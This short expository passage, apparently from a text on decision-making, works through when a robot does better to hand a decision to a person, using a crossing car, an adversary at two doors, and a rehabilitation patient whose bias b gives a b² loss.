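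Deferring also takes time, which a car at a crossing may not have, and whether it helps depends on whom the robot asks. At the two doors, an opponent would name the wrong one, so the robot would have to consult somebody else. Handing over the decision works well with the rehabilitation patient, whose interests are close to the robot's. Patients who set the level of help themselves take b more help than the robot would choose, which gives the robot a loss of b². At b = 1/20 this loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.016 if the robot asks the patient and then decides. Letting the patient decide remains better for the robot until b reaches about 0.29, which is past the point where the patient's answers become useless.
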